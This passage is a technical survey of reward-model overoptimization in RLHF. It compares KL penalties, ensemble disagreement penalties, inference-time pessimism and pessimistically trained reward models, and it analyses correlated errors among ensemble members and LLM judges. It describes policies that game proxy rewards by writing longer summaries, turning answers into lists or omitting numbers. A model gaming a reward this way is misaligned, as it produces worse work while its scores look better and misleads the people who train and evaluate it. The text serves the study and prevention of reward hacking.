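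The penalty is also pessimistic in a precise sense. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a policy trained with it does as well as possible against an imagined adversary who changes the rewards. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response y, with negative values for increases. In the notation used here (the paper writes the KL coefficient as 1/β), the adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

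Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

For any such Δ, Jensen's inequality gives

E_π[Δ/β − log(π/π_ref)] ≤ log Σ π_ref exp(Δ/β) ≤ 0,

so the adversary can lower the policy's expected reward by at most β D_KL(π‖π_ref). It achieves this maximum with Δ = β log(π/π_ref). The KL-penalized objective is therefore the policy's expected reward under the worst permitted change.

In the example at β = 0.5, the adversary lowers the rewards of V and U by 1.64 and raises that of O by 0.36. All three responses then have a reward of 0.36, so moving probability between them would not raise the policy's expected reward. Brekelmans and colleagues identify this as the indifference condition of a Nash equilibrium. They also trained agents in a small grid world, with a positive reward for picking up a pill and a negative reward for stepping in water. When the agent was next to the goal, the worst-case change lowered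 the reward for moving toward the goal and raised the reward for moving toward the water. This change reflects only which actions the agent prefers, since nothing in the task makes the reward for stepping in water uncertain.

If the true reward is in the permitted set, the policy's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus the KL penalty. A larger β makes the set larger, but in the example the true reward is outside it at every β. This is because the true reward equals the proxy reward for O and V and is 4 lower for U, while the constraint allows a decrease only if some other reward increases. Adding 1.71 to every true reward changes no preferences and brings them into the set at β = 0.5, but the guarantee then shows only that the expected true reward is at least −1.35.

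Hahami and colleagues show that the variance penalty also corresponds to an adversary, but this one shifts weight among the ensemble's scores for each response. The two penalties therefore protect against different sets of rewards. The reference policy and β determine the set for the KL penalty, so it treats V and U alike. The set for the variance penalty depends on what the reward models learned from the preference data, so it can distinguish V from U if the models disagree more about U. A developer can use both penalties at once, as in the example.

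### Ensembles with and without a KL penalty

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested the two penalties separately and together. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 demonstrations and sampled two responses from it for each of 46,000 instructions. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the better response in each pair. They also made a copy of the data with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among annotators. On each version of the data, they trained five reward models, which differed only in seed and usually had 44 million parameters. They then optimized the policy against the score from one of these models, the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean with a penalty for variance.

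The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for single reward models. No overoptimization appeared in either case when the policy was selected using the ensemble's minimum reward or its mean reward with a variance penalty, but it did appear with noisy labels when the mean was used alone.

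These gains overstate what the penalty for disagreement contributed. Coste and colleagues report gains of up to these sizes for all three ensemble rules, including the mean, which has no such penalty, so much of the improvement probably came from averaging out random differences between training runs. The penalty helped most clearly at large n with noisy labels, where the gold score began to fall under the mean but not under the two cautious rules. A percentage change in a reward model's score also depends on where the scale's zero is, so the figures are more useful for ranking the methods than for judging how much better the responses were.

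Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 PPO steps without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization and ended with higher gold scores than the mean or a single model, but the gold score still declined. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2 and finished with a much lower gold score. At every coefficient tested, the minimum and the variance penalty matched or beat the average single model, and their lead was greatest when the coefficient was small.

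The drawback of the large coefficient is the one expected from the example for a penalty that can't distinguish V from U. *ODIN* (2024) reports the same trade-off for answer length. A larger β kept policies from writing ever longer answers, but it also held them near their starting point and lowered their win score. Once the researchers capped the reward for each response, changing β made little difference.

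Coste and colleagues also tracked the ensemble's variance during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy maximized the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The penalty kept the policy among responses on which the members agreed, but the need for a small KL penalty suggests that the members were sometimes wrong about those responses.

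The results held across a range of settings. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Most reasonable values of λ worked. The cautious rules still helped with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy. However, the label noise was artificial. The researchers chose which labels to reverse without regard to content, whereas human annotators may consistently favour long or confident answers.

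### Pessimism about the whole distribution

In best-of-n sampling, n has to do two jobs. A larger n makes it more likely that the samples include an excellent response, and it also makes it more likely that they include one the reward model badly overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put numbers on this conflict. They measure the reward model's error on the reference policy's own responses,

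ε² = E_{π_ref}[(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))²],

where r̂ is the proxy reward and r* the true reward. They measure how well the reference policy covers a better policy π* by the *coverage coefficient*

C = E_{π*}[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

If π* always gives one response that the reference policy produces 1% of the time, C is 100.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most

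C/n + ε√n.

The first term is the risk of missing a good response, and the second is the damage from overoptimization. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1.03 at n = 10, 0.19 at n = 159 and 1.00 at n = 10,000. These values show how the bound falls and then rises, but they are not predictions because the constants are missing. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems best-of-n has a loss of order ε^(2/3) even at the best n, and that a different method can reduce the loss to order √C ε. For ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is 0.046, almost five times ε.

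Their method, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which also appears in the analysis of conservative Q-learning. It takes three steps:

1. Sample N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold τ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − τ)/β) over the samples is 1.
3. Sample again, accept each response with a probability proportional to max(0, (r̂ − τ)/β), and return the first one accepted.

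The accepted response comes approximately from the policy

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) max(0, (r̂(x, y) − τ)/β).

If the score is above the threshold, an extra point of reward adds 1/β to the ratio π/π_ref, whereas under a KL penalty it multiplies that ratio by e^(1/β). Increasing the number of samples N only brings the output closer to the same target policy, so it doesn't select for ever higher scores. Developers can set β once and then use as many samples as their budget allows.

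The chi-squared divergence suits this purpose because it controls how much the reward model's error can grow when the policy moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|r̂ − r*| = E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref)|r̂ − r*|] ≤ √(E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref)²]) · ε,

and the expectation under the root is the coverage coefficient of π itself, which equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence as Huang and colleagues define it. The KL divergence gives no comparable bound. A policy can have a modest KL divergence and still put too much weight on a few rare responses, and Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that KL-penalized policies can miss the optimal rate however β is set.

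In experiments on GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. With inference-time pessimism, accuracy did not fall, and the proxy reward of the responses stopped rising at a level set by β. These experiments used the same OpenAssistant reward model that researchers later used to test caution.

*From Curiosity to Caution*, the 2026 paper that penalizes prediction error, calls inference-time pessimism "overly conservative in practice". Adam Block is an author of both papers, which gives the criticism some weight. The later paper observes that inference-time pessimism rarely beats best-of-n with the best choice of n. Matching that result is still useful, because a developer without access to the true reward doesn't know the best n for each prompt. The later paper's main experiments compare caution with ordinary best-of-n, so they don't measure how much performance inference-time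 pessimism loses by being conservative.

The paper attributes the conservatism to a penalty on the whole distribution treating all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. This happens in the example, where V and U have equal reference probabilities and proxy rewards, so the formula for π gives them equal probabilities at every β. At β = 0.5 each gets 4.9%, and the expected true reward is zero, as it was with the KL penalty.

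This does not conflict with the proof that inference-time pessimism is optimal. That proof covers methods that use only samples, their reference probabilities and their proxy rewards, which are not enough to tell V from U. An uncertainty estimate adds information, so a penalty based on it can do better if the estimate is good.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

PET, the method of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, needs no separate uncertainty estimate. It starts from an ordinary reward model r and fine-tunes it to minimize

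E[r(x, y_best)] − E[r(x, y_ref)] + κL(r).

Here y_best is the response that the current reward model scores highest among n samples, y_ref is a response from the reference policy, L is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the preference data and κ sets the weight of L. Each training step samples new responses and lowers the score of y_best relative to y_ref, while L penalizes changes that contradict the annotators' preferences. Scores therefore fall most where the preference data do not support them, which is also where an ideal uncertainty penalty would be large.

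This kind of training normally needs a second network trained to exploit the reward model, and training the two against each other is often unstable. PET doesn't need the second network because best-of-n with score r already gives the highest average r of any best-of-n policy with the same n.

The researchers tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1-billion-parameter models for both policy and reward. A 32-billion-parameter language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The table gives the percentage of wins and the KL divergence from the reference policy after PPO:

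| Reward model | With KL penalty: wins / KL | Without: wins / KL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 / 9.2 | 7.2 / 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0 / 11.6 | 40.8 / 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but PET did not. This is good evidence that PET removed many of the errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. The researchers conclude that KL regularization is unnecessary with a pessimistic reward, and that the usual penalty rules out good policies far from the reference policy.

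The results support the first conclusion better than the second. The best PET policy's win rate against human summaries was only 0.6 percentage points higher than that of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and its KL divergence was twelve times as large. A policy far from the reference policy can therefore be good, but this one was hardly better than one close to it. When both methods used a KL penalty, their policies ended at fairly similar distances from the reference policy, and the one trained with the ordinary reward model did better by 4.2 points. PET may have done worse because it is already pessimistic, and the researchers designed it to work without the added pessimism of a KL penalty.

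PET's advantage was larger in other tests. With best-of-n sampling at n = 64, it raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. In a test where models continued film reviews in a positive tone and a classifier defined the true reward exactly, PET with PPO scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best alternative.

The paper's theory does not explain the PPO results. Its guarantee applies to best-of-n policies that the preference data cover well, and it assumes that some reward model in the class is exactly right. Reward model fine-tuning used n = 64, for which the KL divergence is at most about 3.2. PPO then took the policy to a KL divergence of 114, far beyond the range seen in fine-tuning. The results were still good, which is encouraging, but they come from only one task.

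Adversarial training has given similar results with a larger model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policies trained against reward models hardened this way. A language-model judge preferred these policies to ones trained against the ordinary reward model, and they had a lower KL divergence per token. The most heavily hardened reward model had a higher loss on held-out comparisons than the ordinary one but still produced better policies.

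### What a fair comparison requires

An uncertainty penalty usually lowers the reward of unusual responses, so it tends to keep the policy closer to the reference policy. In the example, it reduced the KL divergence from 1.38 to 0.90. If a policy has already passed the peak of its true reward, anything that holds it back will look like an improvement, and a larger β might do just as well. A fair comparison therefore requires equal KL divergence. In the example, lowering β to about 0.445 brings the policy with the uncertainty penalty back to a divergence of 1.38, and its expected true reward is still 0.88, compared with zero for the KL penalty alone.

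Best-of-n makes it easy to compare scoring rules at equal KL. If no two responses tie, the chosen response is the highest-scoring of n random draws, whatever the score measures. Its quantile u under the reference policy then has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n for every scoring rule. Two rules with the same n therefore have the same KL. Reinforcement learning doesn't fix KL in this way, so researchers have to plot true reward against KL for each method, as Eisenstein and colleagues do, or adjust the coefficients until the KL values match. They also have to measure KL in the same way. Coste and colleagues estimate it for PPO as the average of ½(log π/π_init)², where π_init is the initial policy. This is close to the true divergence only when the policies are similar, so their figures of up to 150 can't be compared with PET's 114.

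Both coefficients also need tuning, because a well-chosen λ will beat a badly chosen β and vice versa. The baseline should be run with its best β, and the penalized method with its best pair of β and λ. Tuning by gold reward makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because a developer would have to pay for human judgments to tune this way.

The gold reward has to be independent of the reward used in training. If a judge shares the reward model's bias toward long answers, it will give the policy higher scores for exploiting that bias. An exact answer check avoids this problem but works only where answers have a checkable form.

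Finally, the methods should use equal compute. An ensemble of five reward models with 44 million parameters each has 220 million in total, and a single larger reward model would also reduce overoptimization. Coste and colleagues answer that a larger reward model needs more pretraining, while extra ensemble members need only fine-tuning. This is a fair point for a developer who has no larger pretrained model, but it does not show that penalizing disagreement is the best use of the same number of parameters.

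| Experiment | Coefficients tuned | Equal KL | Independent gold reward | Equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, best-of-n | Yes | Yes, at each n | Yes | No, five reward models against one |
| Coste and colleagues, PPO | Yes | Only by reading across curves | Yes | No, five reward models against one |
| Caution on GSM8K | Yes | Yes, at each n | Yes, an answer check | Nearly, one small extra network |
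| PET with PPO on summaries | No, taken from earlier work | No, 114.0 against 9.2 | Partly, a language-model judge | No, an extra training stage |

Caution on GSM8K comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and the best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues meet all but the last. Neither changes the policy's weights. For reinforcement learning, the evidence that an uncertainty penalty beats a well-tuned KL penalty comes mainly from the 2023 PPO runs, which used a small policy and artificial label noise. The 2026 work on adversarial training reports better quality at lower KL, which is more persuasive than better quality at higher KL. Runs with a larger β on the ordinary reward model would still be needed to show that quality didn't improve simply because the policy moved less.

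The PET researchers tried to include inference-time pessimism as a baseline, but they could draw only 64 samples per prompt, compared with 8,192 in the original work, and the method won few comparisons. They left it out because they thought the small sample had probably put it at a disadvantage.

### When good answers lose reward

Too much pessimism also has a cost. With β fixed at 0.5, the example gives these results for different values of λ:

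| λ | Probability of V | Probability of U | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.304 | 0.139 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.0001 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.02 |

Once U has almost disappeared, a larger λ only takes reward away from V. At λ = 20 the policy is nearly the reference policy again. The broad peak fits Coste and colleagues' finding that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. The peak is broad in this example because V's variance is forty times smaller than U's.

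A good answer that is also novel may not have such a low variance. If the ensemble's scores for V varied as much as those for U, both would have a variance of 4, and λ = 0.5 would reduce both rewards to zero. The policy would then stay at the reference policy. If V's variance were 6, its probability would fall below its starting value, to about 0.1%. An unusual but correct proof could be penalized this way, as could a helpful answer in a style that the annotators never saw. Coste and colleagues warn of a similar drawback to taking the minimum over the ensemble.

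Some of this loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that uses only samples and proxy rewards will, on some problems, fall short of the better policy by at least ¼√C ε. If the best answer has a reference probability of 1%, C is 100 and the loss can be 2.5ε. At 0.01%, it can be 25ε. The loss of their own method also includes a term βC, so a high β adds the most loss when the best answers are rare. The limit for offline learning similarly depends on uncertainty along the best policy's path.

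New labels can reduce an uncertainty penalty but not a KL penalty. Suppose annotators compare V with other responses and confirm that it is good. After the ensemble is retrained on these comparisons, its variance for V might fall from 4 to 0.1, which would reduce the uncertainty penalty at λ = 0.5 from 2 to 0.05. The KL penalty for producing V 26 times as often as the reference policy would still be 1.64, because it depends on the policy's probabilities and not on the labels.

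## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

A disagreement penalty lowers a response's reward only if the ensemble's members score it differently. If they all overrate it by the same amount, the penalty is zero and the response keeps its inflated score. The penalty's usefulness therefore depends on how closely disagreement tracks error, which researchers can measure if they have reference scores.

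### Ensembles built on one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving made this measurement for summaries of Reddit posts in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They built each ensemble from a single pretrained language model of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member started with its own random scoring layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons. The correct preferences came from an oracle, a reward model trained on all the human comparisons. They sampled the ensemble's training labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities, so they knew exactly how much of the uncertainty about each pair was aleatoric. The error on a pair was the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted preference and the oracle's.

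Pairs on which the members disagreed more tended to have larger errors, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variance in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that annotators preferred a summary about as often as the ensemble predicted. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated overall without showing which predictions are based on too little data.

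The same weakness appeared when Gleave and Irving used ensembles to choose which 4,096 comparisons to have labelled. Choosing the pairs with the highest variance produced no better reward model than choosing at random, although a similar method had often helped in simulated robotics and Atari games. Most earlier successes involved networks trained from scratch, whereas these ensemble members all came from one pretrained model, which Gleave and Irving suspected made them too alike. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps each network close to its pretrained state, but this also keeps the members close to one another. They proposed pretraining several smaller models separately, and thought that ensembles with thousands of members might also be enough.

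They studied only summarization, and their comparisons used existing summaries. Training a policy may be a harder test of the ensemble, because it pushes the policy toward responses that score well.

### Varying the pretraining

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion directly using T5 models they had pretrained from scratch. For each task and model size, they had 25 reward models, so they could compare ensembles whose five members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The reward models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with their source.

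The 25 largest TL;DR reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data, with an average of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more in their scores for summaries that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by other reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when measured by those with different pretraining. The drop from 2.21 to 1.96 comes from errors specific to one fine-tuning run, and the further drop to 1.68 comes from errors common to runs that share their pretraining. An error common to all 25 models would raise all three figures equally, so this comparison cannot detect it.

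To measure quality, the researchers trained a larger T5 reward model on the same preference data. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which this evaluator scored the selected response above a response from the reference policy. The ensembles used the mean score, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for the assistant task.

| Task and size | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
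|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Varying the pretraining helped in every row of the table, which supports the suspicion that ensemble members share errors because they share a pretrained base. Penalizing disagreement added little, so most of the gain came from averaging out the errors of individual models. For the largest TL;DR ensembles with different pretraining, subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5% and taking the minimum gave 88.3%, both slightly below the plain mean. These methods beat the mean only with smaller TL;DR models, by about one percentage point.

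Reinforcement learning moved the policies further and exposed more errors. With the smallest TL;DR reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the evaluator's score from −0.46 to −1.78 when training used a single reward model. The score still fell, from −0.34 to −0.82, when training used the mean of five separately pretrained reward models. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, to evaluate policies trained with the largest reward models. This evaluation showed more overoptimization than the T5 evaluator's scores did. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can share their errors, so the win rates in the table may be too high.

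### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues read the outputs of policies trained with 770-million-parameter reward models and found five ways the policies had drifted far from the starting model's behaviour. All five persisted when the reward came from an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

On the assistant task, about half of the answers became lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its members used alone. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. On TL;DR, the length of the summaries doubled, as did the longest sequence they shared with the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Leaving out numbers is an easy way to score well for factual accuracy, because a summary without them can't get one wrong.

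The preference data explain some of these habits better than others. Annotators preferred slightly longer TL;DR summaries and slightly more copying, so every reward model could learn these small preferences, which training then exaggerated. But lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the labels don't obviously explain why several separately trained reward models came to favour them.

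The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far away, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose five reward models add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points per 100 words, while true quality stops improving after 200 words. At 1,000 words, the mean score is 10 points and the true value is 2. The standard deviation is only 0.7, so subtracting it removes less than a tenth of the 8-point excess. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, the penalized score would keep rising with length up to 20,000 words.

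This conclusion is more negative than that of Coste and colleagues, who found that an ensemble with a small KL penalty stopped overoptimization. The members of their ensembles differed only in fine-tuning, so greater diversity cannot explain their better result. A more likely reason is that they used artificial labels with random errors, which do not push every member toward long answers or lists the way a consistent habit among human annotators can. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and examined the outputs directly. They also trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL coefficient, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during a run.

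### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem mathematically. In a simple version, member j of an ensemble of J reward models gives response y to a fixed prompt the score

r_j(y) = q(y) + b + c(y) + u_j(y).

Here q is the true quality, b is a constant offset, c is the error that all members share and u_j is the member's own error. Both kinds of error average zero over the responses the policy might produce. The individual errors have equal variance and are independent of c and of one another. Write r̄ for the mean score and ū for the mean of the individual errors. Then

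r̄ = q + b + c + ū, and r_j − r̄ = u_j − ū.

Averaging the members doesn't reduce the error they share, and subtracting one member from another cancels it. Apart from the constant b, the error of the mean has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is Var(u)(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on c.

Let σ² = Var(c) + Var(u) be the error variance of one member, and let ρ = Var(c)/σ² be the correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the sum of J errors contains J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of their mean:

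σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J = σ²/J_eff, with J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Averaging J correlated members thus reduces the error variance as much as averaging J_eff independent ones. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or town give similar answers. For five members it gives:

| Correlation ρ | Effective members | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
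| 0 | 5.00 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 0.40σ² | 0.60σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.60σ² | 0.40σ² |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.80σ² | 0.20σ² |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.92σ² | 0.08σ² |

The last two columns always add up to σ². So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree less has the larger error in its mean score. Adding members cannot make up for a high correlation. At ρ = 0.5, 25 members are equivalent to 1.92 independent ones, and no ensemble, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.

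### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

If every member gives longer answers higher scores, the longer answers may be better, or they may be no better and the members may share a bias toward length. The scores would be the same in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone cannot separate true quality from shared error, whatever pattern the error takes. For any function h(y) that averages zero over the responses, such as one that rises with length, replacing the true quality q with q + h and the shared error c with c − h leaves their sum unchanged. Every member's score therefore stays the same, as does any statistic computed from the scores. The data fit both accounts equally well, so choosing between them requires outside evidence, such as new human judgments or an exact answer check, or a further assumption about the errors.

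The proof holds for an ensemble of any size, including the thousands of members Gleave and Irving had in mind. Adding members makes the estimate of individual error more precise, but the shared error still cancels out of the differences between members.

Noise in the outside evidence can make the members' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose a developer measures quality q as q + η, where η is independent noise with variance τ². Subtracting this measurement from each member's score adds −η to every member's apparent error, just as a shared error would. If the true errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, their correlation appears to be (ρσ² + τ²)/(σ² + τ²). With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.2 and τ² = 0.5, it appears to be 0.47, and four members appear equivalent to 1.67 independent ones instead of 2.5.

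Two quality measures with independent errors would solve this problem, but such measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned evaluators from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. In another test, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, but the researchers measured quality with a fifth learned evaluator, so noise may account for part of the apparent overlap.

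### How much error a search can exploit

Best-of-n sampling searches for high scores, so it tends to find responses with large positive errors. Let z_i be the error of the ensemble's mean score on response i, and suppose that E[exp(tz_i)] ≤ exp(t²v/2) for every t. A normal error with mean zero and variance v meets this condition. For any t > 0, the expected largest error among n responses satisfies

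E[max z_i] ≤ (1/t) log Σ E[exp(tz_i)] ≤ (log n)/t + tv/2.

Choosing t = √(2 log n / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives

E[max z_i] ≤ √(2v log n).

Apart from the constant offset b, this limits how far, on average, the chosen response's score can exceed its quality. The bound on exploitable error therefore grows with √log n (√log K in the paper's notation). The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the n responses is at most twice this bound, because errors can both raise the chosen response's score and lower the best one's.

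For normal errors, v equals σ²/J_eff. With σ = 1 and five members whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, the bound is 1.82 at n = 16 and 2.58 at n = 256. Adding unlimited members with the same correlation would lower the bound at n = 256 only to 2.35, while five members with independent errors would lower it to 1.49.

These are upper limits, and the actual damage may be much smaller. When the errors are independent and normal, the largest error grows at this rate as n becomes large, but the response with the highest score may not have the largest error. The argument extends to an adaptive search only if the condition on the errors still holds given everything the search has already tried. Reinforcement learning may break that condition, because it moves the policy toward responses with inflated scores.

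### An audit of the combining rules

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a better rule for combining scores could make up for correlated errors. They fixed five evaluators and sampled up to 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems from the language model SmolLM2-360M. They used part of the data to set up the rules and kept 120 problems for the final comparison.

At n = 32, choosing by the mean score found a correct answer to 10.0% of the test problems. The minimum, a disagreement penalty and a rule that weighted evaluators by their error covariances each reached 10.8%, which is one more problem, so none of them clearly beat the mean. The best single evaluator reached 7.5%, and a perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. Averaging all five evaluators did help, raising the share of problems answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points over the average for single evaluators (95% interval 0.3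 to 5.8).

The audit covers one task and a very weak generator, which solved the problems in only 3% of its attempts. With so few correct answers, the audit could easily have missed the benefit of a moderately useful disagreement penalty. Its result still agrees with the best-of-n experiments on larger T5 reward models, where the ensemble mean usually performed best or close to it.

### Selection for shared errors

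Suppose two poor responses are equally common under the reference policy and both have a true quality of 0. All five members of the ensemble overrate the first by 1 point. Only one member overrates the second, but by 5 points. Both have a mean score of 1, so an optimizer that used the mean would treat them alike. Their variances are 0 and 4, and subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance gives penalized rewards of 1 and −1. At β = 0.5, the first response's probability is multiplied by e², about 7.4, and the second's by e⁻², about 0.14, before rescaling. The response with the shared error ends up about 55 times as common as the other.

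The penalty lowers the reward for responses that the ensemble members score differently, but not for errors that they all share. The mistakes that remain in a penalized policy's output are therefore more likely to be shared ones. Coste and colleagues found low disagreement during their penalized PPO runs, but this is weak evidence that the policy avoided shared errors, because disagreement would also stay low if the policy moved toward them.

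In the earlier example, the penalty worked only because the ensemble members' scores varied much more for the exploit U than for the sound improvement V. If every member overrates U by a similar amount, so that the variance for U is 0.1, the same as for V, the expected true reward is again 0.

Penalizing the spread of the members' scores may do little even against individual errors. If these errors are normal, with the same variance for every response, the mean score is statistically independent of the spread, so a large spread is not evidence that the mean is too high. If the shared error is also normal and neither error depends on quality, training with a KL penalty raises the average shared error by Var(c)/β and the average individual error by Var(u)/(Jβ), for any λ. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5, five members and β = 0.5, these increases are 1.0 and 0.2.

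The penalty helps when occasional large mistakes raise both the mean and the spread, or when members disagree more about responses they have less data on. If such cases are rare among ordinary samples, their rarity would help explain why cautious rules did so little better than the mean in best-of-n tests.

### Correlated errors in other uses of language models

The experiments so far concern reward models and similar evaluators. Other researchers have studied language models in other roles and found that separately developed models often make the same mistakes, though reward models may differ.

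*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one implies the other, and compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 human annotators. The same models also judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models in which one response in each pair is known to be better. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) asked small language models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up.

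| Study | Task | Models | Error correlation between models | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relation between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | Better of two responses | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Bugaud | Questions about images | 17 | 0.67 within families, 0.53 across | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Numerical estimates | 15 | 0.59 | about 1.6 |

The effective number for the image models comes from a different formula, based on how many independent patterns the errors contain. The last figure comes from applying J_eff to the correlation between single answers from different models. After Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged each model's answers to a question, the errors of different models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 in versions of the calculation that gave extreme questions less influence.

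The RewardBench result is the closest to reward modelling because the judges made the same kind of choice that preference data record. The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 92.7% of pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on 99.5%.

Using models from different developers only partly reduced the overlap in errors. Among the sentence judges, the average error correlation was 0.05 higher for models from the same family than for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family mattered more for the image models, but even across families their errors were far from independent.

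*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 language models, which, according to Kohli, agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also reports correlated errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič summarize both as finding stronger correlations among more capable models. If this also holds for reward models, replacing an ensemble's members with more capable ones could make their remaining errors harder to detect.

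Mistakes in the reference answers could make these correlations look too high, as a noisy quality measure does, but they are unlikely to explain most of the overlap. On 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. In the numerical study, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by about 5%.

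Fortuna and Bertalanič also showed that copies of a model can come to agree without removing an error they share. They let the copies see one another's estimates and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of estimates within a group fell by 93%, while the part of the error common to all the copies changed by less than 1%.

### Where disagreement still predicts error

Disagreement is still a useful sign of possible error. When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer about a sentence pair, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. But all nine were wrong in the other 9.1% of unanimous cases, which would almost never happen if the judges were independent.

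*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found that disagreement was a stronger signal of error in a study of simulated survey respondents. Six language models estimated how people in 12 countries would answer 60 questions. An estimate counted as invalid if it was more than ten percentage points from the human result. Invalid estimates showed more disagreement than valid ones 71% of the time for a single country's answers and 87% of the time for differences between two countries, where chance would give 50%.

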